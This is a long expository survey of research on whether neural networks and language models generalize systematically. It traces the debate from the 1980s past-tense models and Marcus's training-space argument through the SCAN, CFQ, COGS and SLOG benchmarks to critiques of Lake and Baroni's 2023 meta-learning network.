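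The network scored 28.6% on unseen irregular verbs. This is not a fault, since nobody can work out "went" from "go". Most of the verbs it got right were ones like "retell", whose root "tell" was in the training set. When it got an irregular verb wrong, it always produced a regular form, such as "throwed", as people tend to do with unfamiliar verbs. A rule-learning program got every unseen regular verb right but every irregular verb wrong, including those it had trained on.

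It is less clear whether the network generalizes as people do. The few regular verbs it got wrong included "thun" for "thin", "traud" for "try" and "drooled" for "drawl". Pinker and Prince had criticized the 1986 network for unnecessary vowel changes like these, though the newer network makes them much less often.

Kirov and Cotterell also compared the network with 24 people who had supplied past tenses for invented verbs such as "rife". They ranked the verbs by the network's probabilities and by people's choices, then measured how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms ("rifed") and 0.45 for irregular ones ("rofe"), compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule-learning program. Much of the variation in people's answers remained unexplained.

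The objection about human-likeness goes back to what the two theories predict. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, under Pinker's theory the regular ending applies uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means, while under the connectionist theory sound and meaning make a difference. Experiments in the early 1990s favoured Pinker on this point. People gave regular past tenses to odd-sounding invented verbs like "ploamph" as reliably as to ordinary-sounding ones like "plip", whereas the 1986 network's answers depended heavily on how closely a new verb resembled familiar ones.

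More recent networks also differ from people on some patterns. In Spanish, *pongo* ("I put") shares its unusual stem with subjunctive forms such as *ponga* and *pongas*. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used data from 107 Spanish speakers, who had seen two forms of an invented verb, each with a different stem, and supplied a third form. The transformers learned the pattern from real verbs, but none extended it to the invented verbs the way the speakers did.

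### Language models and invented words

Large language models learn inflection as a by-product of predicting text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) gave models a wug test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with 30 invented words in each language. A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did. This suggests that the amount of available text matters more than how hard the rules are, although four languages are too few to establish it. The researchers made each invented word by changing the first consonant of a real one, which made the test easier because a model could often find the right ending by analogy with the original.

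A speaker also has to know when not to extend a pattern. English speakers say "the sleeping child" but avoid "the asleep child", although most adjectives can come before a noun. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on both skills, using invented words so that the models could not rely on memory. The models could interpret new combinations, but they did not learn to avoid the ones that speakers avoid. They readily extend patterns to new words, sometimes when they should not, which is the opposite of the failure that critics predicted in 1988.

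### Marcus's training space

All these tests use new words made of familiar sounds or letters. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus asked what happens when an item contains something the network has never encountered. He accepted that networks can *represent* a rule such as "the output equals the input", but argued that the networks psychologists were then using could not *learn* it from a limited range of examples and extend it to all inputs. He later raised related doubts about image generators.

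Marcus made the claim precise by defining a "training space". Suppose that each input is a list of features that are each 0 or 1. A new input lies inside the training space if each of its values occurred in the same position during training, even if the combination is new. If a network has trained on 101 and 011, then 111 is inside, because each position has contained a 1. An input lies outside if it has a value that never occurred in that position. Marcus argued that standard networks can generalize inside the space but not outside it.

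*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a short example. A network learns to copy four binary numbers:

1010 → 1010
0100 → 0100
1110 → 1110
0000 → 0000

It then receives 1111. People whom Marcus asked answered 1111. The network generally answers 1110.

The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers. It changes each connection by an amount that follows this formula:

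change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The fourth input is 0 in every training example, so the last factor is 0 and so is the product, however large the error. The connections from the fourth input therefore keep their initial random weights. The 1986 past-tense network had the same property because its training procedure changed only the connections from active input units.

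Meanwhile, the fourth output unit learns to stay off because its correct answer is always 0. In a simplified network without intermediate units, training might give this unit a bias of −3 and connections of −1 from each of the first three inputs, while the connection from the fourth input stays at its starting value of, say, 0.1. The input 1111 then produces a total of −3 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 = −5.9. The logistic function, which is usually used to turn such totals into values between 0 and 1, gives about 0.003, so the unit stays off and the answer ends in 0.

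Learning to copy the first three digits does not help the network copy the fourth, because the connections into each output unit change only in response to that unit's own error. Intermediate units, which all the outputs share, do not solve the problem, because each output unit still has to learn separately how to use them.

Prior training on the fourth digit did not help either. *Relations between Variables* describes a network with an extra input that set whether it should copy a binary number or invert it, turning each 1 into 0 and each 0 into 1. The network was trained to invert all 16 four-digit numbers, but to copy only those that ended in 0. Its training therefore included eight numbers ending in 1, but it still failed to copy 1111.

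Marcus found the same problem in a well-known network by Jeffrey Elman that predicted the next word of a sentence and had a separate unit for each word. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it could not complete "a blicket is a …". Elman replied with a case in which his network did generalize. Marcus answered that this case lay inside the training space and did not involve a rule like copying, which requires a different output for every input.

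The argument has two limits. As Marcus acknowledged, answering 1110 is not a mathematical mistake, since no training example ended in 1. It is wrong only compared with what people do, and his evidence about people in this case was informal. The result also depends on how the network receives its input. If a single unit represents a whole number by its level of activity, one connection with a weight of 1 will copy any number. The failure occurs when different units represent different parts of the item.

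### Infants and the rule "ABA"

Better evidence about people came from an experiment that Marcus and three colleagues published in 1999. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable sentences from an invented language. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li", and others heard ABB. The test sentences used only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The researchers measured how long the infant looked at a flashing light next to the loudspeaker while each test sentence played.

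The infants looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard. Infants could also tell AAB from ABB, so they were not just listening for a repeated syllable. Marcus concluded that they had extracted an abstract pattern and extended it freely to new syllables. A standard network with a separate input unit for each syllable could not do this, for the same reason that the copying network could not produce the final 1.

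Connectionists replied that the infants might have powerful ways of generalizing that are not rules. Infants might have learned these before the experiment, and they could help ordinary statistical learning extend to new sounds. For example, if a network has already learned to detect whether two sounds match, "wo fe fe" contains a familiar value, "same", in a familiar place, so the test falls inside the training space. The reply is plausible because the infants had been hearing speech for seven months, whereas Marcus's networks started from random weights. But it doesn't explain how a network could learn to detect matches between sounds it has never heard.

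The experiment is therefore good evidence that infants generalize in a way that the networks of the 1990s could not, but it does not show that infants do so by manipulating symbols.

### How a transformer copies

A language model can usually repeat an invented name that a user has just typed, and one common mechanism for this has two steps. Suppose a text mentions "Dweezil Zorn" and later contains "Dweezil" again, and treat each name as a single token. First, an attention head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "Zorn" is marked as preceded by "Dweezil". Then, at the later "Dweezil", another head's query matches that mark, and the head copies information from the position of "Zorn", which raises the probability that the next token will be "Zorn".

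The transformer uses the same weights to compute queries, keys and values for every token at every position, so learning to copy "rose" also changes how it copies "Zorn". This removes much of the independence that caused the failure in Marcus's example, although developers still train the weights by back-propagation. Griffiths and colleagues credit attention with letting transformers recombine knowledge on the fly.

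*Relations between Variables* lists five things a system needs to extend rules freely. The system must keep variables distinct from the items that fill them, represent relations between variables, attach particular items to variables, apply operations to any item, and learn the relations from examples. The copying mechanism meets most of these conditions. Its queries and keys specify a role, such as "whatever followed this word before", and its values carry the item that currently fills that role. The relation between role and item is the same for every item, and the network learns it from text. It is doubtful that the mechanism can apply operations to any item, because it works reliably only for items that resemble those the network has trained on.

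### Untrained symbols and greater lengths

Invented words rarely test this condition, because language models split unfamiliar words into tokens, shorter pieces that appeared in the training data. "Blicket" might become two or three of these tokens in a new order, which puts it inside the training space.

Marcus's argument does apply to a token that never occurred in training. Each token in a model's vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Looking up an embedding is mathematically the same as switching on one input unit and leaving all the others off. If a token never occurs, its input unit is always 0, and training never gives it a useful embedding. The token is also never the correct next token, so training only makes it less likely as an output. The model therefore learns not to produce it, even when it should copy it.

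*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tested how three models choose between "a" and "an" before a token that had never appeared in training. The researchers asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the new token as the final noun. They gave this token 500 different embeddings, each statistically similar to those of real words, and varied each one along a single direction related to how a word sounds. This strongly shifted the models' choice of article. The models could not have memorized the right article for a token they had never seen, so they had learned a general pattern. But the pattern applied to the new token because the researchers had built its embeddings from features found in the embeddings of real words.

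Length causes a similar problem. In some transformers, each position has its own learned list of numbers. If the training texts have at most 50 tokens, training never adjusts the list for position 51, and a network that can copy 50 items may fail on 51. Griffiths and colleagues report that many standard networks have trouble with sequences longer than those in training, and a meta-learned network from 2023 had trouble with longer repetitions. Better ways of encoding position help substantially, as does meta-learning on suitable invented languages. Griffiths and colleagues add that people also fail on some long inputs, such as sentences with several nested clauses, and that psychologists usually blame limited memory.

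Marcus's claim still holds for the networks he described because it follows from how they learn. He did not extend it to all networks trained by back-propagation, and he allowed that an architecture that implements operations on variables might escape the limit. The broader claim would be false, since transformers can copy words invented after their training. Transformers avoid the limit partly because they have such an architecture, with weights that apply to every item, and partly because their developers break almost any text into pieces that appeared in the training data.

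## SCAN, CFQ and COGS: tests of new combinations of known parts

By 2017 recurrent networks were the best machine translators, and most of the sentences they translated were not in their training data. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) invented a command language called SCAN to test whether such networks generalized by learning rules. Two larger tests, CFQ and COGS, followed within three years. In all three, networks did almost perfectly on new examples of familiar kinds but badly on new combinations of known parts.

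### SCAN

A SCAN command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump", "walk", "run" and "look" each name an action. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a command, "left" and "right" put a turn before an action, "opposite" doubles the turn, and "around" repeats the turn and the action four times. "And" joins two commands in order, while "after" joins them in reverse order. Together with "turn", these words form 20,910 commands.

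In the command "jump around right after walk twice", "after" means that the second half comes first. "Walk twice" gives WALK WALK, and "jump around right" then gives RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP. In the new-verb test, the training data contains "jump" only as a one-word command, but it contains "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, including "run around right after walk twice". To translate the "jump" version correctly, the network has to put JUMP where RUN would go.

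Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks. When they held back a random fifth of the commands for testing, the best version got 99.8% right. When they trained on commands that needed at most 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. Giving that network the correct length of each answer raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point was only part of the problem. On the new-verb test, the best score was 1.2%.

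The same test with "turn left" as the new command gave 90.3%. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data contained many other examples of it. Even so, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The networks' internal representations suggest why "jump" was so hard. The representations of "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while the closest match for "jump" reached only 0.15. Nothing in training had linked "jump" to the other verbs, so what the network learned about them did not carry over to "jump". Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training data raised the score on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

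Lake and Baroni concluded that current networks could not extract systematic rules. They suspected that people would find the "jump" test easy, but did not test anyone. They also suggested remedies, including meta-learning and more built-in structure, so their claim was about the networks of the time.

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalization it was designed for. The parts of a SCAN answer depend little on one another, so a simple model can do well without any interesting composition. Models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of turning actions back into commands. A high SCAN score is therefore weaker evidence of systematicity than it seems.

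### CFQ and compound divergence

SCAN's designers chose by intuition which combinations to leave out of training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) instead measures how much the combinations in a test differ from those in training. Its dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions or CFQ, has 239,357 English questions, many of them about films. A network must translate each question into SPARQL, a language for querying databases.

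A program generates the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. A simplified training set might contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test might ask "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The atoms are the same, but the compounds are new. Leaving aside some weighting of overlapping compounds, the measure is:

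compound divergence = 1 − the sum, over all compounds, of p^0.1 × q^0.9

Here p is a compound's share of the training data and q is its share of the test data. If every compound has the same share in both, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. The divergence is 1 if training and test have no compound in common.

The small exponent on p means that it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training than how often. Suppose two compounds have shares of 90% and 10% in training and 10% and 90% in the test. The sum is about 0.12 + 0.72, which gives a divergence of about 0.15. If the second compound never occurs in training, the training shares become 100% and 0%, the sum falls to about 0.13 and the divergence rises to 0.87.

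Keysers and colleagues then divided the data to make compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7, while keeping the atoms nearly equal. They tested a recurrent network and two kinds of transformer. The three scored between 97.4 and 98.5% on a random division but only between 14.9 and 18.9% at maximum divergence, despite about 96,000 training examples. Their most common error was to leave out part of the query. Compound divergence accounted for more than 80% of the variation in accuracy between divisions, while differences in length accounted for at most 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), accuracy also fell with divergence in networks designed for compositional generalization.

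### COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to ordinary English. A network reads a sentence and has to write its meaning in a logical notation. "A cat smiled", for example, becomes

cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)

which means that x_1 is a cat and x_2 is an event of smiling done by x_1. The numbers are positions in the sentence, counted from zero. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

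The test has 21 types of new combination, with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, like the hedgehog case. The other three are structural. One is the pizza case, which puts a prepositional phrase inside a subject, and the other two nest prepositional phrases or "that" clauses more deeply than in training.

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of recurrent network from scratch. All three scored between 96 and 99% on new sentences of familiar types. The transformer scored 35% on the new combinations, and the recurrent networks scored 32% and 16%. All three got almost none of the structural cases right. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped, but could only help with lexical cases. Kim and Linzen inferred that higher scores would require networks with a stronger built-in bias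 towards structure.

### How the scores rose

The 35% partly reflected how the transformer was trained. Kim and Linzen followed the common rule of ending training once performance on held-back examples of familiar types stopped improving. Networks master those examples early, so training ended before they had learned to generalize. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned this rule off in the original code, and the score rose to 65%. With other changes to the settings, it reached 81%.

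This network had the same general design and no added bias towards grammatical structure, so Kim and Linzen's inference was wrong about the overall score. The inference held up better on the structural cases, all of which the improved network still got wrong. A network can fail all of these and still score 81% overall because 18 of the 21 types are lexical. Csordás and colleagues' network also had an advantage over the original ones, because they compared settings by their scores on the new combinations. Scores on familiar types were already near 100% under every setting, so they were no use for this comparison.

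Relative encoding, which represents how far apart two items are instead of giving each position its own code, improved results on the SCAN length test. With training limited to commands requiring at most 22 actions, the usual cutoff, accuracy rose from 0 to 20%. When training included commands requiring up to 26 actions, the best version scored 100%. The lower cutoff removes some combinations from training altogether, and these make up 80% of the test. The new encoding largely solved the length problem but not the problem of missing combinations.

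Moisio and colleagues report that transformers scored close to 100% on SCAN's new-verb test, with "jump" as the new verb, after Arkil Patel and colleagues added more verbs to the training data in 2022. The networks still saw "jump" only on its own, but they also saw many more verbs that all behaved alike, which makes it easier to learn that verbs are interchangeable. Lake and Baroni had earlier got a smaller improvement by adding examples of "jump" itself.

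Special architectures raised scores by building in some of the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Convolutional networks, which process a sequence through small overlapping windows, did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* notes that their errors were unsystematic, so the networks had not fully mastered any rule. Some systems with symbolic components reached 100% on SCAN, though Csordás and colleagues point out that methods designed for SCAN brought limited gains elsewhere. The best-known example on COGS is the AM-Parser, in which a neural network assigns each word a type and hand-written rules combine the types. It scored above 98%, according to *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022). This result shows the value of combining a network with rules, but not that a network can learn the rules.

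Large language models solved the SCAN length test by writing out intermediate steps. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues gave a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family 14 worked examples that showed it how to break a command into shorter ones and translate them in order, reusing earlier answers. The model scored at least 99%, compared with 16% using ordinary chain of thought. Unlike the networks of 2017, it had been trained on a vast amount of text and code, was shown how to divide the problem, and had a short program to expand its shorthand for repeated actions. Since the same model did so badly with ordinary chain of thought, the success can't be explained by scale alone, or by contamination of the training data with SCAN, which had been public for years.

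### Variety of phrase types

Plain transformers still failed the structural cases in COGS, and *ReCOGS* (2023) attributed this to incidental features of the logical notation. In the training data, subjects never have a prepositional phrase, so the parts of the answer that describe such a phrase never come first or use the lowest position numbers. A network can learn these regularities as if they were rules. Adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order broke the regularities, and accuracy on the pizza case rose from 0 to 20.5%.

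Moisio and colleagues proposed a different cause in 2026. COGS has about 400 nouns, but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase like "a cat", and a phrase like "a cat on a mat". They call the number of ways to build a given type of phrase its type diversity. If many kinds of noun phrase occur both as subjects and as objects, the data provide good evidence that noun phrases are interchangeable. COGS provides little such evidence, because it has so few kinds and one of them never occurs as a subject.

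They tested this by adding new kinds of phrase to the COGS training data one after another, but never a subject with a prepositional phrase. They trained each transformer from scratch 12 times and averaged the results. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the pizza case |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
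| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row controls for quantity, since it has about as many words as the most varied natural dataset, yet the network still failed. Verb tenses are another control, because they add variety without adding kinds of noun phrase, and the gain from them was well within the variation between runs. The overall rise is not in doubt, but the size of each step is uncertain because that variation was large, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for the relative-clause row.

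A smaller experiment is evidence against the notation being the main cause. When phrases like "a dog eating a bone" appeared only as subjects, the position numbers and word order became more varied exactly where the test requires it, but accuracy was 0.2%. When the phrases appeared as both subjects and objects, accuracy was 32.0%. The 73.3% reached with natural phrases is better evidence than the final 92.4%, which relied on invented phrases. These join two nouns with a nonsense word, much as a preposition does, so they come close to showing the network the structure being tested.

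Moisio and colleagues also built 120 versions of SCAN that varied in the number of verbs, verb-phrase types and ways to combine whole phrases. At each of these three levels, accuracy on a new item started at around 0 to 3% and rose to between 60 and 90% as the training data included more items of the same type. Structural generalization was no harder than lexical generalization when the training data had similar variety for both.

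In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, which conflicts with Keysers and colleagues' view that compound divergence captures the core difficulty. The test stayed the same, and the training data became less like it only because they contained more kinds of phrase. CFQ's splits raised divergence by moving the test away from the training data. Both results can be right, but they mean that the measure does not distinguish a harder test from a richer training set, so a high value alone does not show that a test is hard.

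More varied data did not fully solve the problem either. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS with 17 types of structural generalization, including relative clauses, questions and clauses nested inside one another. On the SLOG types that Moisio and colleagues scored, changes to the data raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Most of the gain came from more varied noun phrases. Accuracy on subjects with relative clauses rose only from 0% to 1.8%. Moisio and colleagues do not claim that enough variety would bring transformers to human level.

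### Are the structural tests fair?

The pizza case breaks Geiger and colleagues' rule for fair tests. That rule assumes a learner that is essentially a lookup table of the kinds of input each operation has taken. In 2025 Jabbar and colleagues went further and called the pizza case ill-posed. They showed that it becomes easier when the training data includes a few such sentences, and that lexical cases become harder when a new word's contexts differ from those of similar words.

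Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that some cases are harder than others. People regularly understand grammatical subjects whose exact structure they have never seen before, such as a long clause about a hedgehog that ate a cake and went to sleep in its burrow. Kim and Linzen had similarly defended the test by arguing that children probably do not hear modified nouns in every grammatical position, yet learn a general rule. For nesting, they cited evidence that people understand three to five levels, and the networks they tested failed at those depths too.

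Every training set in the table above breaks Geiger's rule, since none has a subject with a prepositional phrase, but the network still got most of the test right after training on several of them. A test can therefore be passable without meeting the rule. The first row partly supports the other side, because the original COGS data contained very little evidence for the intended generalization over a narrower one. Children hear much more varied noun phrases than COGS contains, so the score of zero on COGS is a poor basis for comparing networks with children.

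The two nesting cases have a more specific flaw because their deeper sentences are longer and need answers with position labels that never occurred in training. Marcus described this problem of untrained symbols, and Moisio and colleagues excluded both cases because of it. The labels were probably not the only difficulty, since Kim and Linzen's networks ended the answer too early in 90% of the nesting errors.

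### Pretrained models, reinforcement learning and SLOG

Most language models are pretrained on a large body of general text before any training on a particular task. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two pretrained models from 2024, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 7 billion, on SCAN, COGS and CFQ. With ordinary training on correct answers, Llama averaged 81.1% on CFQ's maximum-divergence tests, where networks trained from scratch had scored below 20%. On the SCAN length test it scored 11.9%, less than the best recurrent network of 2017.

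Fu and Liu then added reinforcement learning. The model produced eight answers to each training question, and the procedure favoured those that scored above the group's average. One version of the reward counted only exact matches, while another also gave credit for the right parts or the right pattern. Llama's best scores rose to 23.4% on SCAN length, 83.9% on COGS and 83.9% on CFQ, and Qwen's gains were similarly modest. Given many attempts at a question, models with and without reinforcement learning did about equally well. The method seems mainly to have made the models more likely to choose a correct answer they could already produce. Because the models learned to give answers directly, these scores are a poor guide to what reasoning models can do.

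Pretraining helped less on SLOG. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists overall scores of 27.1% for a transformer trained from scratch, 40.6% for pretrained T5, 40.1% for pretrained Llama, and 70.8% for the AM-Parser. On sentences whose subjects contain prepositional phrases, T5 scored 0.8% and Llama 28.9%. Unlike the models Jabbar and colleagues tested, these two struggled with such subjects despite their training on ordinary English, so familiarity with a structure evidently does not guarantee that a model can translate it into a new notation.

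Wei's own system reached 67.3% without hand-written rules for combining words. It repeatedly updates the representation of each word from those of its neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere. It got 11 of the 17 types entirely right, including sentences nested up to 12 levels deep, on which T5 and Llama mostly failed. But unlike the original networks, which had only sentences and answers, it also had a pretrained language model to process the words, grammatical labels for every training sentence, and a conventional parsing program to turn its output into meanings.

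When Wei sorted two of the intermediate scores by finer grammatical pattern, the system had gotten either every sentence of a given pattern right or every one wrong. It got none of the subjects with prepositional phrases right. Wei attributes the failures to operations missing from the training data, which is consistent with the view of Moisio and colleagues that coverage matters.

Papers disagree about how much is missing from SLOG's training set. Wei and *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) both describe it as identical to that of COGS, with no relative clauses or questions. Moisio and colleagues say it includes both. The latter account is probably right, because Wei counts 32,755 training examples in SLOG, while Kim and Linzen's COGS has 24,155. Some of SLOG's supposedly new structures may therefore be less new than Wei's analysis assumes.

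### From small networks to neural networks in general

The claim that small networks, trained from scratch on the original data, fail on new combinations has largely held. Csordás and colleagues showed that Kim and Linzen had underestimated transformers on lexical cases, but better settings did not fix the failures on structural cases and raised accuracy on the standard SCAN length test only to 20%. Adding layers does not seem to help either, since *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) found that depth had minimal effect in small transformers on a SCAN-like task.

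Recent work also supports Lake and Baroni's idea that the failures come from how networks represent the parts, though the details differ. Lake and Baroni had found that the network's representation of "jump" was too far from those of the other verbs. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, found that small models trained on SCAN tend to fail when the representations of the parts in a command overlap, apparently because the parts interfere with one another. They could predict which combinations would cause failures without running the model on them.

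Evidence from several of the tests now contradicts the wider claim that neural networks cannot learn to combine known parts systematically, and these failures do not establish it. The clearest counterexample is the new-verb test, which small transformers passed without pretraining, written steps or symbolic components once the data contained enough other verbs. The title *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* is also too strong, because an ordinary transformer handled most of the pizza sentences after training on more varied phrases, although nobody has shown the same for every structure in SLOG.

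Lake and Baroni's claim about efficiency has fared better. They suggested that a lack of systematicity helps explain why networks need so much training data. In a small translation experiment, they taught a network the sentence "I am daxy", which contains an invented adjective, and then tested it on eight similar sentences, such as "you are daxy". It translated only one correctly. The later successes mostly came from giving networks more to learn from, whether dozens of extra verbs, several more kinds of noun phrase or a large part of the web. Lake and Baroni expected a person to need only one example of the new word, but a person already has years of experience with other words. None of these experiments gave people and networks the same starting point.

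## The 2023 claim that meta-learning met the 1988 challenge

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a network could handle new combinations as well as people do. They wrote that they had "successfully" addressed the 1988 argument that networks cannot account for the systematicity of thought. This optimistic claim is easier to judge than most because it specifies a system, a task and a standard of success, which is human performance.

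### Practice on 100,000 small languages

In ordinary training, a network stores the meaning of a word like "jump" in its weights. Lake and Baroni's method, meta-learning for compositionality, prevents this by constantly changing the meanings. A program generated 100,000 miniature languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them, such as repeating a disc or swapping two groups of discs. For each language, the network received 14 study examples and a new phrase as a single input, and had to produce the right sequence of colours. After training, its weights were fixed, so it could learn another language only from the examples in its input. The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

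In one version of the test language, the study examples include these:

dax → YELLOW
fep → RED
blicket → PINK
gazzer → GREEN
blicket wif → PINK PINK PINK
fep zup dax → RED YELLOW RED
dax kiki blicket → PINK YELLOW
blicket wif kiki fep → RED PINK PINK PINK

"Wif" repeats the disc before it three times. "Zup" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, and the last example shows that it applies after the other operations. "Gazzer" appears only on its own in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN.

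One test phrase is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before "kiki" gives GREEN RED GREEN, and the part after it gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. Swapping them gives the answer, YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN RED GREEN, which is longer than any answer in the study examples.

### People, the network and GPT-4

Lake and Baroni gave the task to 25 people recruited online, who learned the operations one at a time and could look at the examples throughout. The table compares their accuracy on the ten test phrases with that of several models, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model.

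| Who or what answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People | 80.7% |
| Meta-trained network, best of ten training runs | 100% |
| Meta-trained network, average run | 92.9% |
| Same type of network, trained only on the 14 examples | 0% |
| GPT-4, examples sorted by length, all questions at once | 58.0% |
| GPT-4, one question at a time | 39.0% |
| GPT-4, examples in random order | 14.0% |

Lake and Baroni's human score excludes five people who failed attention checks, and answers from stages in which a participant had not mastered the examples. The comparison with GPT-4 is less even. The small network had practised on 100,000 languages of the same kind, whereas GPT-4 had no such training and was limited to 256 tokens for all ten answers, which left little room for written steps. Adding five practice languages to its prompt did not help. Lake and Baroni expected that later models might do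 better, and GPT-4's score does not indicate what current models can do.

### Other phrases in the same language

Lake and Baroni tested their network on only ten phrases, a small sample of the language. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) kept the original study examples and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 other test phrases. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none. Some of the 25 may combine operations whose order the study examples leave open, as "dax zup gazzer wif" does, so 25 may overstate the failures. The 24 mixed results are harder to excuse, because only the assignment of words to colours changed.

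The network often failed on a phrase that differed by only one word from one it had solved. Goodale and Mascarenhas took "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif" from the original test and changed the first word to give "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif". The correct answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN YELLOW GREEN YELLOW, but the network gave the correct pattern for only 46% of the colour assignments. It was right 62% of the time when the word that occurs only on its own was green, and 16% of the time when that word was yellow.

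The original phrase was a weak test of structure because a learner that wrongly treats everything after "zup" as one unit still gets the correct answer, six green discs. The same mistake gives a wrong answer on the altered phrase, where it accounts for about a quarter of the network's answers. Another 30% don't match any way of dividing up the phrase.

Lake suggested by email that the order of the study examples might be responsible. Shuffling them raised accuracy on the altered phrase to 64%, which Goodale and Mascarenhas took as further evidence of fragility. Lake and Baroni had called GPT-4 fragile because its score depended on the order of the examples. The same standard counts against their network, though its score dropped much less than GPT-4's.

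Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed how many times "wif" repeats a disc. Every operation in training had produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn to produce a disc nine times or only once. The failure at nine is unsurprising, because the network had never produced an answer that long. Length cannot explain the failure at one, because the network gives one-disc answers to plain colour words. They then trained a new network on shorter and longer operations but none of length four, and it could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

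Goodale and Mascarenhas used the version of the network trained only on correct answers, so these failures don't come from imitating human mistakes. Lake and Baroni had conceded part of the problem in 2023, writing that the method works only if a new language resembles the training languages. But they had also reported over 99% accuracy on 26 operations that never occurred in training, which seems to conflict with the network's failure to repeat a disc once.

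### Right on the parts, wrong on the whole

Two studies from the Technical University of Darmstadt help resolve this. In 2025, Woydt and colleagues examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during development. If we ignore the choice of words and colours, 179 of them used three operations that had already appeared together in a training language. A network could therefore score well by recognizing familiar operations and working out which words stood for them.

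On the worst of the 200 languages, the network was right only 41% of the time, largely because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but the other examples gave enough information to tell them apart. Woydt and colleagues had tested a version trained to make some human-like errors, so that training could have caused some of the mistakes. It probably didn't cause most of them, since a later study found similar scores on this language for all three versions that Lake and Baroni released, including the one trained only on correct answers.

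The later study, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), retrained the network and reached 95.2% accuracy on new phrases from the same 200 languages. The network also did well on new operations that combined familiar features, with 95% accuracy on those that arranged two discs into a sequence of seven. When an operation broke a pattern common to all the training languages, for example by taking three discs or ignoring one of its two, accuracy fell to between 13 and 45% for the transformer and an older recurrent network. Lake and Baroni's 26 new operations were of the easier kind, since they were new sequences with a familiar form.

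In another test, Willkomm and colleagues withheld the definition of a word that stood for two discs, although the remaining examples implied it. The network could reproduce all of those examples, but it answered with a single disc when asked what the word meant on its own. Every colour word in its training had stood for one disc.

The most damaging result involved nothing unfamiliar in this way. Willkomm and colleagues used one operation that swaps two groups of discs and another that joins them in their existing order. The study examples included both operations, separately and together, and the network reproduced every example. It was then tested on interpreting phrases that alternated the two operations over three steps. It scored 0% on swap-join-swap phrases and 2.6% on join-swap-join phrases.

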